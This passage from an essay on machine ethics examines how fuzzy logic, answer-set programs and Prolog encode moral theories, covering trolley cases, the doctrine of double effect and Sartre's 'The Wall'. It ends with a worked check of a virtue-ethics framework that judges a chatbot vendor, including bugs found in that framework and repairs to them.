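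The verdict itself is also doubtful. The patient is seriously ill and has reduced mental capacity. MedEthEx, which uses a learned ranking of duties, gives a refusal less weight when the patient is not fully autonomous. In Baldi and colleagues' example, reduced capacity raises the estimated risk but leaves the weight of the refusal at 9.

### Duties that depend on degree

All the methods so far depend on somebody deciding whether a word such as "substantial" or "disproportionate" applies. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies it to a care robot that must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but must still open them if an undressed user is highly distressed. This is another exception to an exception, and it is hard to apply because distress is a matter of degree.

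The robot measures the user's blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and also uses their age. A heart rate can be partly "medium" and partly "high". Each fuzzy rule links a combination of levels to low, medium or high distress, valued at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A rule applies as strongly as its weakest condition, and the final score is the average of the distress values, weighted by the strength of the rules. For instance, if the rules for medium distress apply with strength 0.55 and those for high distress with strength 0.45, the score is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635.

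Assadi and Inverardi's own example also has a score of 0.635. They set the threshold for high distress at 0.6, arguing that high distress dominates above that score, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed. But if only the medium and high rules apply, the high rules do not outweigh the medium ones until the score passes 0.65, and with that threshold the robot would keep the curtains closed.

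In their clothing example, a top counts for 0.4 and trousers for 0.5, which together exceed the user's threshold of 0.8 for being dressed, but a second pair of socks adds nothing to the first. A programmer has to decide for each duty whether repeated violations add up, as Max's aunts do, or count only once, as the socks do. Ten misleading advertisements are probably worse than one, but leaking the same customer's address ten times may not be ten times as bad as leaking it once.

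## Modelling actions and consequences so that moral theories can be compared

Drechsler and Plump's method compares options only after somebody has stated which duties each option violates, and van Otterlo's requires a number for every outcome. Supplying this information is manageable for a single decision. But if a program's facts already include "this act violates the duty to protect life", somebody must do most of the moral reasoning before the program runs, and do it again for each new decision.

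The trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, shows the difficulty. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Bystander case, Hank can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the Footbridge case, Ian can stop it only by shoving a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both actions save five people and kill one, yet many people accept turning the trolley but reject shoving the man.

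The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, offers an explanation. It permits an act with a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. Hank would save the five even if the side track were empty, whereas Ian needs the man's body to stop the trolley.

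### Labels written in by hand

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007), applied the doctrine to six trolley cases. Their program derives how each available action ends and discards any action that ends in an intentional killing. From the remaining actions it picks the one with the fewest deaths. With the names changed, these rules describe the endings of Bystander and Footbridge:

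```
ending(five_saved, unintentional(N)) :- trolley_diverted, deaths(N).
ending(five_saved, intentional(N)) :- person(X), blocks_trolley(X), deaths(N).
```

The programmer chose the labels `unintentional` and `intentional`, which are the program's only basis for classifying a killing as intentional. Swapping them would reverse both verdicts without changing the trolley, the tracks or the people.

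Pereira and Saptawijaya also had to model each case separately. For a variation of Footbridge in which either a man or a rock is next to Ian, they replaced their general rule about preferring fewer deaths with one that mentions the rock.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object that programs of this kind state the link between an act and its moral status instead of deriving it. Each new dilemma then needs a new program, and nobody can use the programs to compare moral theories.

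### From events to verdicts

Berreby and colleagues divide the work among four models, written in ASP, and a verdict passes through them in order.

1. The action model starts from the initial situation and the actions people perform, and works out what happens at each later moment.
2. The causal model takes this history and works out which events led to which.
3. The model of the Good determines which events are good or bad. It multiplies the number of people affected by a weight for those people and a weight for the value or right at stake.
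4. The model of the Right uses the causal links, and the weights if the theory needs them, to classify each action as permissible or impermissible.

The first two models contain no moral terms, so a Kantian and a utilitarian can both use them. The third and fourth models are separate because people who agree that we should maximise the good may disagree about what is good.

In one example, a doctor must choose between three experimental treatments for a severe disease. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. However, 30 of Gamma's cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

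The doctor first takes helpfulness to be the only value, so that a cure counts for 1, a death for −1 and an unchanged patient for nothing. Berreby and colleagues then replace this model of the Good with one based on the right to life. Under their rules, any event that involves people and doesn't violate the right counts as good, so an unchanged patient now counts for 1 as well. Working through the rules gives these totals:

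| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total for helpfulness | Total for the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Act utilitarianism, which permits only the action with the best total, now permits Alpha instead of Gamma, although the treatments, their effects and the utilitarian rule are unchanged. Alpha now has the best total largely because it does nothing for 65 people, which few defenders of a right to life would count in its favour. Because the model of the Good is separate, a critic can trace this result to it and rewrite only that part.

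A code that forbids killing, by contrast, rules out all three treatments under either account of the Good. Rule utilitarianism permits all three under both accounts. It groups them under a single rule, "give uncertain cures", whose total for helpfulness is 20 even though Alpha's own total is negative.

For double effect, the most important rule comes to this, with the names changed and some details left out:

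```
impermissible(Action) :- leads_to(Action, Harm), bad(Harm),
                         leads_to(Harm, Benefit), good(Benefit).
```

The rule makes an action impermissible if the action causes a bad event that in turn causes a good one. Gamma is impermissible because the deaths lead to the transplants. The rule contains no reference to patients or organs, so it would apply just as well to a decision about a trolley or a product.

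The rule is too broad, though, because it applies whether or not anybody wanted the good event. Suppose a faulty heater kills a customer, and the death leads to a recall that saves others. Under the rule, selling the heater uses the customer's death as a means, even if the firm neither foresaw nor wanted the recall.

The rule for Kant's principle about using people merely as means has a similar fault. It prohibits any action that affects people in a way that is not the action's aim, and leaving a patient's condition unchanged counts as an effect. A treatment that cured 99 patients and left one as ill as before would therefore be impermissible. Berreby and colleagues say their rules are only one of many possible translations of these principles.

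Another problem is that the paper gives two names, `benCosts` and `benefitsCosts`, to the cost-benefit test that the double-effect rules rely on. With the names as printed, that condition can never apply, so double effect would permit Alpha by default, whereas in the published results it is prohibited.

The causal model also records what an action starts but not what it prevents. If someone encoded Bystander directly, the only consequence of turning the trolley would be one death, and the action would fail the cost-benefit test. The programmer would have to add the rescue of the five people as an event. The same applies to a safety feature whose value lies entirely in preventing accidents.

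### Means and side effects

*Counterfactual* questions, about what would have happened if something had been different, give a more precise test for double effect. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) holds that a full statement of the doctrine requires them. In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya ask whether the agent would still have reached the goal if the harm had not occurred. If so, the harm is a side effect; otherwise it is a means.

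They illustrate this with two ways to end a war, which kill the same number of civilians. Terror bombing kills civilians in order to frighten the enemy into surrender. Tactical bombing destroys a military target, and civilians nearby die too. In shortened form, the terror bombing looks like this:

```
war_ends :- enemy_terrified.
enemy_terrified :- civilians_die.
civilians_die :- bomb_civilians.
```

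And this is the tactical bombing:

```
war_ends :- target_destroyed.
target_destroyed :- bomb_target.
civilians_die :- bomb_target.
```

The test has three steps.

1. The program looks for an explanation of the observed facts, which are that civilians died and the war ended. In each case the explanation is the bombing.
2. It blocks the conclusion `civilians_die` but leaves the bombing in place.
3. It tries to derive `war_ends` again.

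In the first program, the war would not have ended without the deaths, so they were a means and the doctrine of double effect prohibits the bombing. In the second, the war would have ended without the deaths because destroying the target was enough to end it. Neither program contains a label for intentional killing. The verdict comes from the causal rules, which people can check without agreeing about ethics.

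Step 1 matters when there may be more than one cause. In another example, lightning strikes a dry forest and a fire starts. If a storm is the only explanation, there would have been no fire without the lightning, but if somebody was also having a barbecue, there would have been a fire anyway.

Spare causes are also a problem for the moral test. Suppose the enemy would have surrendered because of a blockade even if no civilians had died. The war still ends at step 3, so the program classifies the deaths as a side effect and permits the terror bombing, even though the commander killed civilians to frighten the enemy. Pereira and Saptawijaya consider a version in which two allies bomb civilians and either attack would have been enough. They treat the attacks as one joint action and block both sets of deaths together. That seems right for allies with a common plan, but it doesn't solve the blockade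 case.

The Loop case is harder for the doctrine of double effect itself. The side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a heavy man on the way. If it had not hit him, the five would have died, so double effect prohibits turning the trolley, but many philosophers think turning it is permissible. Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes doing something *in order that* a harm occurs from doing it *because* the harm will occur, and allows acting *because* the harm will occur.

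Pereira and Saptawijaya encode Kamm's doctrine with another counterfactual. They test whether the trolley would have missed the man if nobody had pushed him onto the track. In Loop nobody pushed him, so the trolley would still have hit him and the action is permissible. In a variation where the agent also pushes him there, the trolley would have missed him without the push, so the action is impermissible. But Kamm's distinction concerns the agent's reasons, and this test depends only on how the man got onto the track. Someone who turned the trolley to kill an enemy would pass the test if the enemy had walked onto the track himself.

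### Comparing the verdicts with public opinion

Pereira and Saptawijaya compared their 2007 results with a summary of experiments by John Mikhail, in which people accepted three of the six cases and rejected the other three, including Footbridge and Loop. The program's judgments matched people's in all six. Their later paper also cites *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), a study that put four trolley cases to about 5,000 website visitors. One was Man-in-front, which resembles Loop except that a heavy object behind the man would stop the trolley anyway. A 2020 study by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, had 70,000 participants.

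| Case | Double effect | Accepted in Hauser and colleagues' study | Accepted in Awad and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track (Bystander) | permissible | 89% | 81% |
| Man-in-front | permissible | 72% | not included |
| Loop | impermissible | 56% | 72% |
| Footbridge | impermissible | 11% | 51% |

Most people in both studies accepted Loop, which the 2007 program prohibits. In the second study, a narrow majority even accepted Footbridge. The two studies are not strictly comparable because Hauser and colleagues asked whether the action was morally permissible, while Awad and colleagues asked what the man should do. Both relied on volunteers who found the website, and about a third of the later sample were young, college-educated men.

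The doctrine is better at predicting which cases people find harder to accept. Hauser and colleagues designed Loop and Man-in-front to differ only in whether the death is a means, and acceptance differed by 16 percentage points. Participants in all 42 countries accepted the side-track case most often and Footbridge least often. Double effect therefore seems to reflect something that influences people's judgements, but a program that returns only "permissible" or "impermissible" cannot show the difference between 56 per cent and 11 per cent acceptance.

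Agreement with a majority wouldn't show that the verdicts are correct. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, a survey of their work, Saptawijaya and Pereira say they aim to show that logic programs can express these doctrines, and do not defend the doctrines themselves.

### A lie that turned out to be true

The agent in the trolley cases knows what will happen. People making decisions about products seldom do, and neither did the speaker in the case that divided Kant and Constant. Constant argued in 1796 that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that a murderer looking for his victim has no such right. Kant replied the next year that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions. Speakers can't control whether what they say is true, only whether they are sincere, so a statement meant as a lie can turn out to be true. Suppose you tell the murderer that your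 friend is out, and your friend has just slipped out without your knowledge. If the murderer leaves and meets your friend in the street, Kant thought, you share the blame for the death.

Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall" (1939) has a similar plot. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangist soldiers interrogate the anarchist Pablo Ibbieta about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Icard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the four-model framework, encode a stylised version in ASP, in which Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house. He first says "Madrid", which is false and protects Ramon. When the soldiers press him, he says "the cemetery", which he also believes to be false. Ramon happens to be there, and the soldiers kill him.

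The program contains two sets of facts, one for what Pablo believes and one for what is true.

| | Pablo's beliefs | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Where Ramon is | the family's house | the cemetery |
| Answers the soldiers would find credible | family's house, cemetery, Madrid | family's house, cemetery |

Both sets also state that the soldiers are hostile and murderous. The same causal rules apply to each set. With the names simplified, some of them are:

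```
search(L) :- says(pablo, L), credible(L).
killed(ramon) :- search(L), at(ramon, L).
escaped(pablo) :- evades(pablo), search(madrid).
harmed(pablo) :- search(L), not at(ramon, L), not escaped(pablo).
```

A killing has a utility of −4 and a harm has a utility of −3. Pablo expects "the family's house" to lead to Ramon's death (−4) and "the cemetery" to lead to his own punishment for lying (−3). He expects no harm if he says "Madrid" and escapes while the soldiers are away searching. In reality, "the family's house" leads to Pablo's punishment and "the cemetery" leads to Ramon's death. If Pablo had said what he believed, the soldiers would have searched a house where Ramon was not hiding, and Ramon would have lived.

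The program then applies three theories, two of them in two versions. Icard and colleagues call Constant's position, that honesty is the rule but has exceptions, "principialism".

| Theory | Test | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | never be dishonest, never enable a killing | impermissible | impermissible |
| Principialism 1 | be honest unless the listener is murderous | permissible | permissible |
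| Principialism 2 | be honest unless honesty would have worse expected consequences | permissible | permissible |
| Consequentialism 1 | best expected consequences | permissible | permissible on its own, but not when compared with every alternative |
| Consequentialism 2 | best actual consequences | permissible | impermissible |

The split verdict in the fourth row depends on which alternatives are considered. Icard and colleagues first judge each statement by itself, and then the program compares complete decisions, including silence and escape. Saying "Madrid" and escaping is the only decision that Pablo believes to be harmless, so it replaces the cemetery lie.

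Alternatives matter for deontologism too. When Icard and colleagues judge the statements alone, deontologism prohibits every answer Pablo could give, because the lies are dishonest and he expects an honest answer to get Ramon killed. *Bounded Morality* (2026) scores any plan that breaks a rule at minus infinity and calls a situation with no permissible plan "moral infeasibility". But Pablo could stay silent, which breaks neither the rule against dishonesty nor the rule against enabling a killing, as they are written. Kant was discussing statements that a person cannot avoid making, and in that case he would have told the truth. Icard and colleagues added the second rule to bring out the conflict.

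### Changing the facts and keeping the rules

Icard and colleagues wrote two variations of the story by changing only the facts. In the more revealing one, a good friend asks Pablo where Ramon is, and Pablo answers "the cemetery". The friend has a private motive to kill Ramon but is not "a murderer by nature", so the programmer deletes only the fact that the listener is a murderer. Principialism 1 now prohibits the lie, because its exception no longer applies. Principialism 2 still permits it, because Pablo expects the truth to be worse. Deontologism prohibits it as before.

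The rules and facts are in separate files, and readers can see which fact separates the two versions of Constant's view. But that fact is a moral label written in by hand, and somebody has to decide what makes a listener count as a murderer. Constant said that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. On that view, a friend who means to kill Ramon has no more right to the truth than a soldier does, and principialism 1 should permit the lie.

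The other variation adds the fact that the soldiers really would find "Madrid" credible. Icard and colleagues report that expected consequences now favour "Madrid" over "the cemetery", while both forms of principialism permit either lie. The two kinds of theory differ, but the new fact cannot be the reason. Expected consequences depend on Pablo's beliefs, and he already thought "Madrid" was credible. Consequentialism 1 singled out that answer in the original story as well. The new fact changes only what really happens, which is that the soldiers leave for Madrid and Pablo can escape.

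The utilities are also facts that an assessor can change. If a harm counted for −5, Pablo would expect the cemetery lie to be worse than the truth, and principialism 2 would prohibit it. Even the original numbers make two harms (−6) worse than one killing (−4), a ranking many people would reject.

Icard and colleagues acknowledge two limits in how the program represents lying. It does not model an intention to deceive, and counts a statement as dishonest whenever the speaker doesn't believe it. An actor reciting a line would therefore count as dishonest. Because of the closed-world assumption, the program also cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a claim nor its denial. If a vendor advertises a toy as safe with no idea whether it is, the program would class the vendor as a liar, just like one who knows the toy is dangerous, though the two probably deserve different criticism.

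### What a firm expected and what happened

Suppose a maker of electric bicycles sold batteries that later caught fire, and its directors had thought the batteries were safe because a supplier forged the test certificates. An assessor can write one set of causal rules about batteries and fires and apply it both to what the directors believed and to the actual facts. Under these rules, the directors' beliefs imply that the sale harms nobody, which bears on whether to blame them. The actual facts imply that the sale burns some customers, which bears on what the customers have lost and whether the firm should recall the batteries.

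The verdict on continued sales changes once the directors learn of the forgery. Saptawijaya and Pereira give a similar example, in which an agent turns a trolley in fog, believing that the side track is straight. As far as the agent knows, the death of the man on that track is a side effect of saving the five. When the fog lifts, the agent sees that the track loops back and that the collision was needed to save them. The doctrine of double effect now prohibits the same action, but the agent can still defend the original decision by what was visible at the time.

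Judging a firm only by what its directors believed would reward directors who never asked about fires. An assessor could avoid this by adding a third set of facts, containing what a reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. The firm was careless if the fires follow from this third set but not from the directors' beliefs, and unlucky if they follow only from the true facts.

The separation also helps people identify what they disagree about. If two directors reach different verdicts on a recall, they can swap one part of their programs at a time and see when the verdicts match. They may find that they agree about ethics and disagree about how often the batteries fail, which an engineer can investigate. They should also check that they have listed the same alternatives, because under a theory that judges actions by whether they are the best option, a warning letter may be acceptable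 until somebody adds a recall to the list.

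## A worked example: judging a company that sells a chatbot

Correa da Silva's framework is small enough to check by hand. In his 2025 article, he proposed putting virtue ethics into a logical theory and said that an executable version was under development. He published that version in April 2026, with an example about a vendor whose chatbot produces one type of material, such as advice on designing marketing campaigns. He wants people to use the framework to write "product justification documents", which record what somebody did with a product and which virtue they did it for. A reader can query such a document to find out whether the actions serve virtue.

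He reports the answer YES for one set of actions. The other verdicts in this example, along with the faults and repairs, come from working through his clauses by hand, not from his paper. Anyone with a Prolog system can reproduce them.

### From actions to virtue

The vendor does five things. It distributes the chatbot through suitable channels, prices it fairly, markets it with careless aggression, gives users detailed documentation, and pursues corporate goals while disregarding the users' interests. With some names spelled out, these are the facts:

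```
action(chatbot, vendor, justice, distribution).
action(chatbot, vendor, justice, fair_pricing).
action(chatbot, vendor, justice, aggressive_marketing).
action(chatbot, vendor, justice, documentation).
action(chatbot, vendor, justice, self_centred_strategy).
```

The word `justice` names the virtue that the action is supposed to serve. Someone enters this label by hand, and here even the self-centred strategy has it, so it may not be good evidence of a motive.

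Each action causes one event. In the rules, P stands for the product, A for the agent and V for the virtue:

```
event(P, A, V, availability) :- action(P, A, V, distribution).
event(P, A, V, fair_price) :- action(P, A, V, fair_pricing).
event(P, A, V, product_push) :- action(P, A, V, aggressive_marketing).
event(P, A, V, proper_info) :- action(P, A, V, documentation).
event(P, A, V, distorted_goals) :- action(P, A, V, self_centred_strategy).
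```

The framework also allows one event to cause another, but the vendor example does not use this.

Two more rules check whether every event on a list has happened. Prolog lists go in square brackets, and `[E|Es]` means a list whose first item is E and whose remaining items are Es.

```
all(P, A, V, []).
all(P, A, V, [E|Es]) :- event(P, A, V, E), all(P, A, V, Es).
```

The example has two possible harms. Hype inflates people's expectations of the chatbot, and misuse happens when users assume that it can design anything at all. A harm occurs if its causes have happened and the events that would prevent it have not:

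```
actualHarm(P, A, V, hype) :-
    all(P, A, V, [product_push]),
    not all(P, A, V, [proper_info]).
actualHarm(P, A, V, misuse) :-
    all(P, A, V, [product_push, distorted_goals]),
    not all(P, A, V, [proper_info]).
```

If a programmer adds a harm and lists two preventive events, the harm occurs unless *both* happen. If either event should be enough to prevent the harm, each needs its own condition with `not`. For a harm that nothing prevents, the programmer should leave the condition out rather than use an empty list. `all` is always true of an empty list, so the condition with `not` would always fail and the harm could never occur.

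The next rules check whether any harm on a list occurs, and a fact links the chatbot's availability to the two harms it might lead to:

```
exists(P, A, V, [H|Hs]) :- actualHarm(P, A, V, H).
exists(P, A, V, [H|Hs]) :- not actualHarm(P, A, V, H), exists(P, A, V, Hs).

potHarms([availability], [hype, misuse]).
```

Finally, two rules lead from events to justice and from justice to virtue:

```
cardinal(P, A, justice) :-
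    all(P, A, justice, [availability, fair_price]),
    potHarms(Events, Harms),
    subset(Events, [availability, fair_price]),
    not exists(P, A, justice, Harms).

virtue(P, A) :- cardinal(P, A, V).
```

The vendor acts justly if the chatbot is available at a fair price and the harms linked to those events do not occur. The last rule requires only one cardinal virtue, so a vendor who is just but intemperate still counts as virtuous.

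### The negated query

Correa da Silva writes the query as ¬virtue(chatbot, vendor), where ¬ means "not", and says that the program replies YES if the actions are driven by virtue. This looks backwards, but it is a proof by contradiction. To prove that virtue is present, one assumes that it is absent and shows that the assumption contradicts the rest of the theory. Prolog supplies the "not" itself, so the user types only the statement to be proved:

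```
?- virtue(chatbot, vendor).
```

A user who copied the paper's negation and typed `\+ virtue(chatbot, vendor)` would get the opposite answer. This operator is negation as failure (SICS manual page, *\+/1*), so a "yes" would mean that Prolog had failed to derive virtue.

The contradiction the program needs for its proof also depends on the closed-world assumption, which rules out any cause the rules don't list. If we read the rules as ordinary "if" statements, hype might occur for some unlisted reason, and the vendor could then lack virtue without contradicting any rule.

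### Deriving the reported answer

With all five actions on file, the derivation runs as follows.

1. `virtue(chatbot, vendor)` requires a cardinal virtue, and the only rule for one concerns justice.
2. Distribution makes the chatbot available and fair pricing gives it a fair price, so both events on the list for justice have happened.
3. Prolog finds the pair that links availability to hype and misuse. Availability is on the list for justice, so the `subset` condition holds.
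4. Prolog tries to derive hype. The aggressive marketing has happened, but so has the documentation, and the attempt fails.
5. It tries to derive misuse. Both causes have happened, but the documentation blocks this harm too.
6. No harm on the list occurs, the condition with `not` holds, and the answer is YES.

If either distribution or fair pricing is missing, step 2 fails and the answer is NO whatever else the vendor does. With those two in place, the other three actions can be present or absent in eight combinations:

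| Aggressive marketing | Documentation | Self-centred strategy | Harms that occur | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none | YES |
| no | no | yes | none | YES |
| no | yes | no | none | YES |
| no | yes | yes | none | YES |
| yes | no | no | hype | NO |
| yes | no | yes | hype, misuse | NO |
| yes | yes | no | none | YES |
| yes | yes | yes | none | YES (the reported case) |

The verdict is NO only when the marketing is aggressive and the documentation is missing. The self-centred strategy can add misuse to the list of harms, but it never changes the verdict. Misuse requires distorted goals as well as everything that hype requires, and hype alone is enough for a NO. Deleting the misuse rule would therefore leave all eight verdicts unchanged.

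It seems odd that a vendor's disregard for its users should make no difference to whether its conduct is judged just. This is probably an accident of the example, since the framework allows a programmer to give the strategy more weight. If misuse required only distorted goals and missing documentation, without the aggressive marketing, the second row of the table would change to NO and the others would stay the same. A programmer who thinks that disregard for users is unjust even with good documentation could add a new harm, caused by distorted goals alone, to the `potHarms` list. Every row with a self-centred strategy would then be a NO, including the reported case.

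### Brackets that the formulas leave out

The rules above include some square brackets that are missing from the paper's formulas. For example, the paper has `potHarms(availability, [hype, misuse])`, but the framework requires a list in place of the bare word `availability`. Brackets are also missing around `properInfo` in both rules for actual harm and around `productPush` in the rule for hype.

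Prolog treats a word and a list containing that word as different things, though the difference is easy to miss. In Wielemaker and O'Keefe's source code for the list library of SWI-Prolog, a widely used Prolog system, the `subset` predicate has one rule for the empty list and one for non-empty lists. The bare word `availability` matches neither, so the condition fails. The program then cannot derive justice for any vendor, and all eight verdicts are NO.

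Restoring the brackets only in `potHarms` does not reproduce the reported answer. The condition `all(P, A, V, product_push)` still fails, so hype never occurs. The condition `all(P, A, V, proper_info)` also fails, even when the vendor has written the documentation, so documentation cannot prevent misuse. The verdict now depends on the strategy instead of the documentation. It is NO exactly when the marketing is aggressive and the strategy is self-centred, and the vendor with all five actions still gets a NO.

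Combined with the two ways of typing the query, this gives four possible results for the five actions:

| | `virtue(chatbot, vendor)` | `\+ virtue(chatbot, vendor)` |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets missing | no | yes |
| All brackets restored | yes | no |

A user who leaves out the brackets and also types the negation gets the expected "yes", although the program has failed to derive virtue. The two mistakes cancel out, and Prolog reports neither as an error. Inspecting the derivation would reveal the problem, and so would removing the fair pricing, because the answer would stay the same.

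### A harmless pair that hides a harmful one

The rule for justice has a more serious fault, which remains even when all the brackets are in place. Correa da Silva describes virtuous behaviour as resting on events none of which is provably harmful. But his rule is satisfied if Prolog finds just one pair of events and harms in which the harms do not occur.

Take the vendor who markets aggressively and provides no documentation. Hype occurs, and the verdict is NO. Now suppose an employee thinks of another risk, that fair pricing might start a price war, and records it:

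```
potHarms([fair_price], [price_war]).
```

Prolog tries the pair for availability and fails because of the hype. It then goes back, tries the pair for fair pricing, finds that no price war has occurred, and answers YES. The vendor's conduct hasn't changed and users are still being misled, but listing another possible harm has improved the verdict. A dishonest vendor could get the same result without thinking of a risk, by adding the fact `potHarms([], [])`, which links no events to no harms.

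To repair the rule, a programmer can move the search for harm into a predicate of its own and then negate the whole predicate:

```
harmful(P, A, V, Basis) :-
    potHarms(Events, Harms),
    subset(Events, Basis),
    exists(P, A, V, Harms).

cardinal(P, A, justice) :-
    all(P, A, justice, [availability, fair_price]),
    not harmful(P, A, justice, [availability, fair_price]).
```

`Basis` is the list of events that the virtue rests on. Prolog now searches all the pairs for a harm that occurs, and the vendor passes only if the search finds none. The eight verdicts in the earlier table stay the same, but the price war no longer helps the vendor.

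The repair has a side effect when the file lists no potential harms at all. The original rule needs at least one pair, so without any it returns NO even for a blameless vendor. The repaired rule finds nothing harmful and returns YES. For the vendor with aggressive marketing and no documentation, the two rules compare like this:

| Potential harms on file | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
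| hype and misuse | NO | NO |
| hype and misuse, plus a price war that has not happened | YES | NO |
| none | NO | YES |

(To try the last row, one has to declare `potHarms` as dynamic.)

The repaired rule, like the condition `not known_defect(P)`, rewards a vendor who never looked for problems. A programmer can prevent this by adding the condition `harms_reviewed(P)` to the rule for justice and entering that fact only after somebody has looked for harms. The vendor in the last row then gets a NO until the review is done, and still gets a NO if the review finds the hype.

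Both versions can also miss a harm listed under an event on which justice does not rest. The example lists hype under `availability`, although aggressive marketing causes it, so a programmer might more naturally write `potHarms([product_push], [hype])`. Justice does not rest on `product_push`, so the `subset` condition fails and the program ignores the pair. If this is the only pair, the repaired rule returns YES in all eight cases. Replacing `subset(Events, Basis)` with `all(P, A, V, Events)` fixes this, because a pair then counts whenever its events have happened. The new check is broader than the one Correa da Silva describes, but it seems closer to what people would want to know about a vendor.

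The rules for `exists` can give wrong answers only if somebody uses them to search for products. Suppose the vendor also sells a camera. Its marketing for both products is aggressive and neither has documentation, but the self-centred strategy applies only to the chatbot. Misuse and hype therefore occur for the chatbot, but only hype occurs for the camera. Prolog answers yes when asked whether a harm on the list `[misuse, hype]` occurs for the camera, but it finds only the chatbot when asked for every product with a harm on that list. Before it can reach hype, it must establish `not actualHarm(P, ...)` for misuse. P does not yet stand for a particular product at that point, so the chatbot's misuse makes this condition fail for all products.

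*~ +Goal*, a page in the manual for ECLiPSe, another Prolog system, describes how such results can arise when a negated goal contains free variables, and an operator that waits until the variables have values. Here it is simpler to delete the condition that uses `not`. This doesn't change the verdict on any named product, because a list contains an occurring harm if its first item occurs or a later one does.

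### Looking for actions that do not serve virtue

A vendor could do a few just things and slip others in with them. Correa da Silva suggests searching for "dead ends", meaning events that do not directly support virtue, in order to find surreptitious actions that may serve other goals. He gives no code for this search, but it needs only a few lines:

```
supports(justice, availability).
supports(justice, fair_price).
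dead_end(P, A, V, E) :- event(P, A, V, E), not supports(V, E).
```

For the vendor with all five actions, the search returns `product_push` (aggressive marketing), `proper_info` (the documentation) and `distorted_goals` (the self-centred strategy). It should return the marketing and the strategy, but not the documentation, because the vendor would fail the standard without it. The search includes the documentation because it helps only by blocking harm and does not contribute to justice directly.

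An alternative is to delete one action at a time and repeat the query:

| Action | Does its event support justice directly? | Verdict if the vendor omits only this action |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | yes | NO |
| Fair pricing | yes | NO |
| Aggressive marketing | no | YES |
| Documentation | no | NO |
| Self-centred strategy | no | YES |

This test flags the two suspicious actions but not the documentation. It works less well for a vendor whose marketing is modest. The documentation then has no hype to prevent, so the verdict without it is still YES and the test flags it as unnecessary. The result also depends on what else the vendor does. If the vendor provides both a printed manual and an online one, and either prevents the harm, the test would flag each as unnecessary because the other would remain.

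Correa da Silva also mentions checking whether the theory's model is minimal, which should ensure that nobody acts for any purpose other than virtue. If he means a minimal model in the usual sense, containing only what the facts and rules support, the check cannot flag any action, because every recorded action, including the self-centred strategy, is a fact and so belongs to that model. If he means the smallest set of actions that still leads to YES, that set is distribution and fair pricing, which again leaves out the documentation.

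It is probably best to record what each event prevents and to exempt those events from the search:

```
prevents(proper_info, hype).
dead_end(P, A, V, E) :-
    event(P, A, V, E), not supports(V, E), not prevents(E, H).
```

With this rule instead of the earlier one, the search returns only the aggressive marketing and the self-centred strategy. Neither is automatically wrong, since harmless things such as a vendor's tax return also don't support justice or prevent hype. The list of dead ends is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask the vendor than for judging it.

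### Is the program stratified?

Correa da Silva relies on stratification to ensure that the program has a single model, but he defines the term unusually. He calls a rule stratified if "free variables occur only in positive literals inside the premise", that is, only in conditions that are not negated. A fact is stratified if it has no free variables.

His program does not meet this definition. Taken literally, the definition excludes almost every rule in the program, because P and A also occur in the conclusions. Even if we ignore conclusions and apply the restriction only to conditions with `not`, the rule for justice breaks it, because `not exists(P, A, justice, Harms)` contains three variables. The rules for actual harm break it too.

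On a more generous reading, a variable may occur under `not` if it also occurs in a plain condition of the same rule, as in the usual definition of a safe rule. The rule for justice passes this test because its plain conditions contain all three variables. The longer rule for `exists` fails because the harm H occurs under `not` and in the conclusion, but in no plain condition. The fact `all(P, A, V, [])` also breaks the definition for facts, because it contains variables.

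By the standard definition, which puts predicates in levels, the program is stratified:

- Level 0 holds `action`, `event`, `all`, `potHarms` and `subset`.
- Level 1 holds `actualHarm`, which depends on the negation of `all`.
- Level 2 holds `exists`, which depends on the negation of `actualHarm`.
- Level 3 holds `cardinal` and `virtue`.

The repaired program is also stratified, with `harmful` on level 2, so the vendor example has a single intended model, as Correa da Silva says.

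His definition would not guarantee this for other programs. The lock company's rules for disclosure and delay contain no variables, so they satisfy his definition on any of these readings, yet they have two answer sets. Someone who extends the framework should therefore check the levels rather than his definition.

He also calls the deductive machinery for this logic complete, but ordinary Prolog is not complete. The framework allows events to cause other events, and if two of them cause each other, Prolog may loop for ever, as it did with complaints and bad press.

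### What the vendor and its critics can use

Most of these faults are easy to repair, and people can find them because the whole standard fits on a page. A policy document that required "just distribution without undue harm" could be just as unclear about whether the absence of one harm excuses the presence of another, and nobody could work through its eight cases to check.

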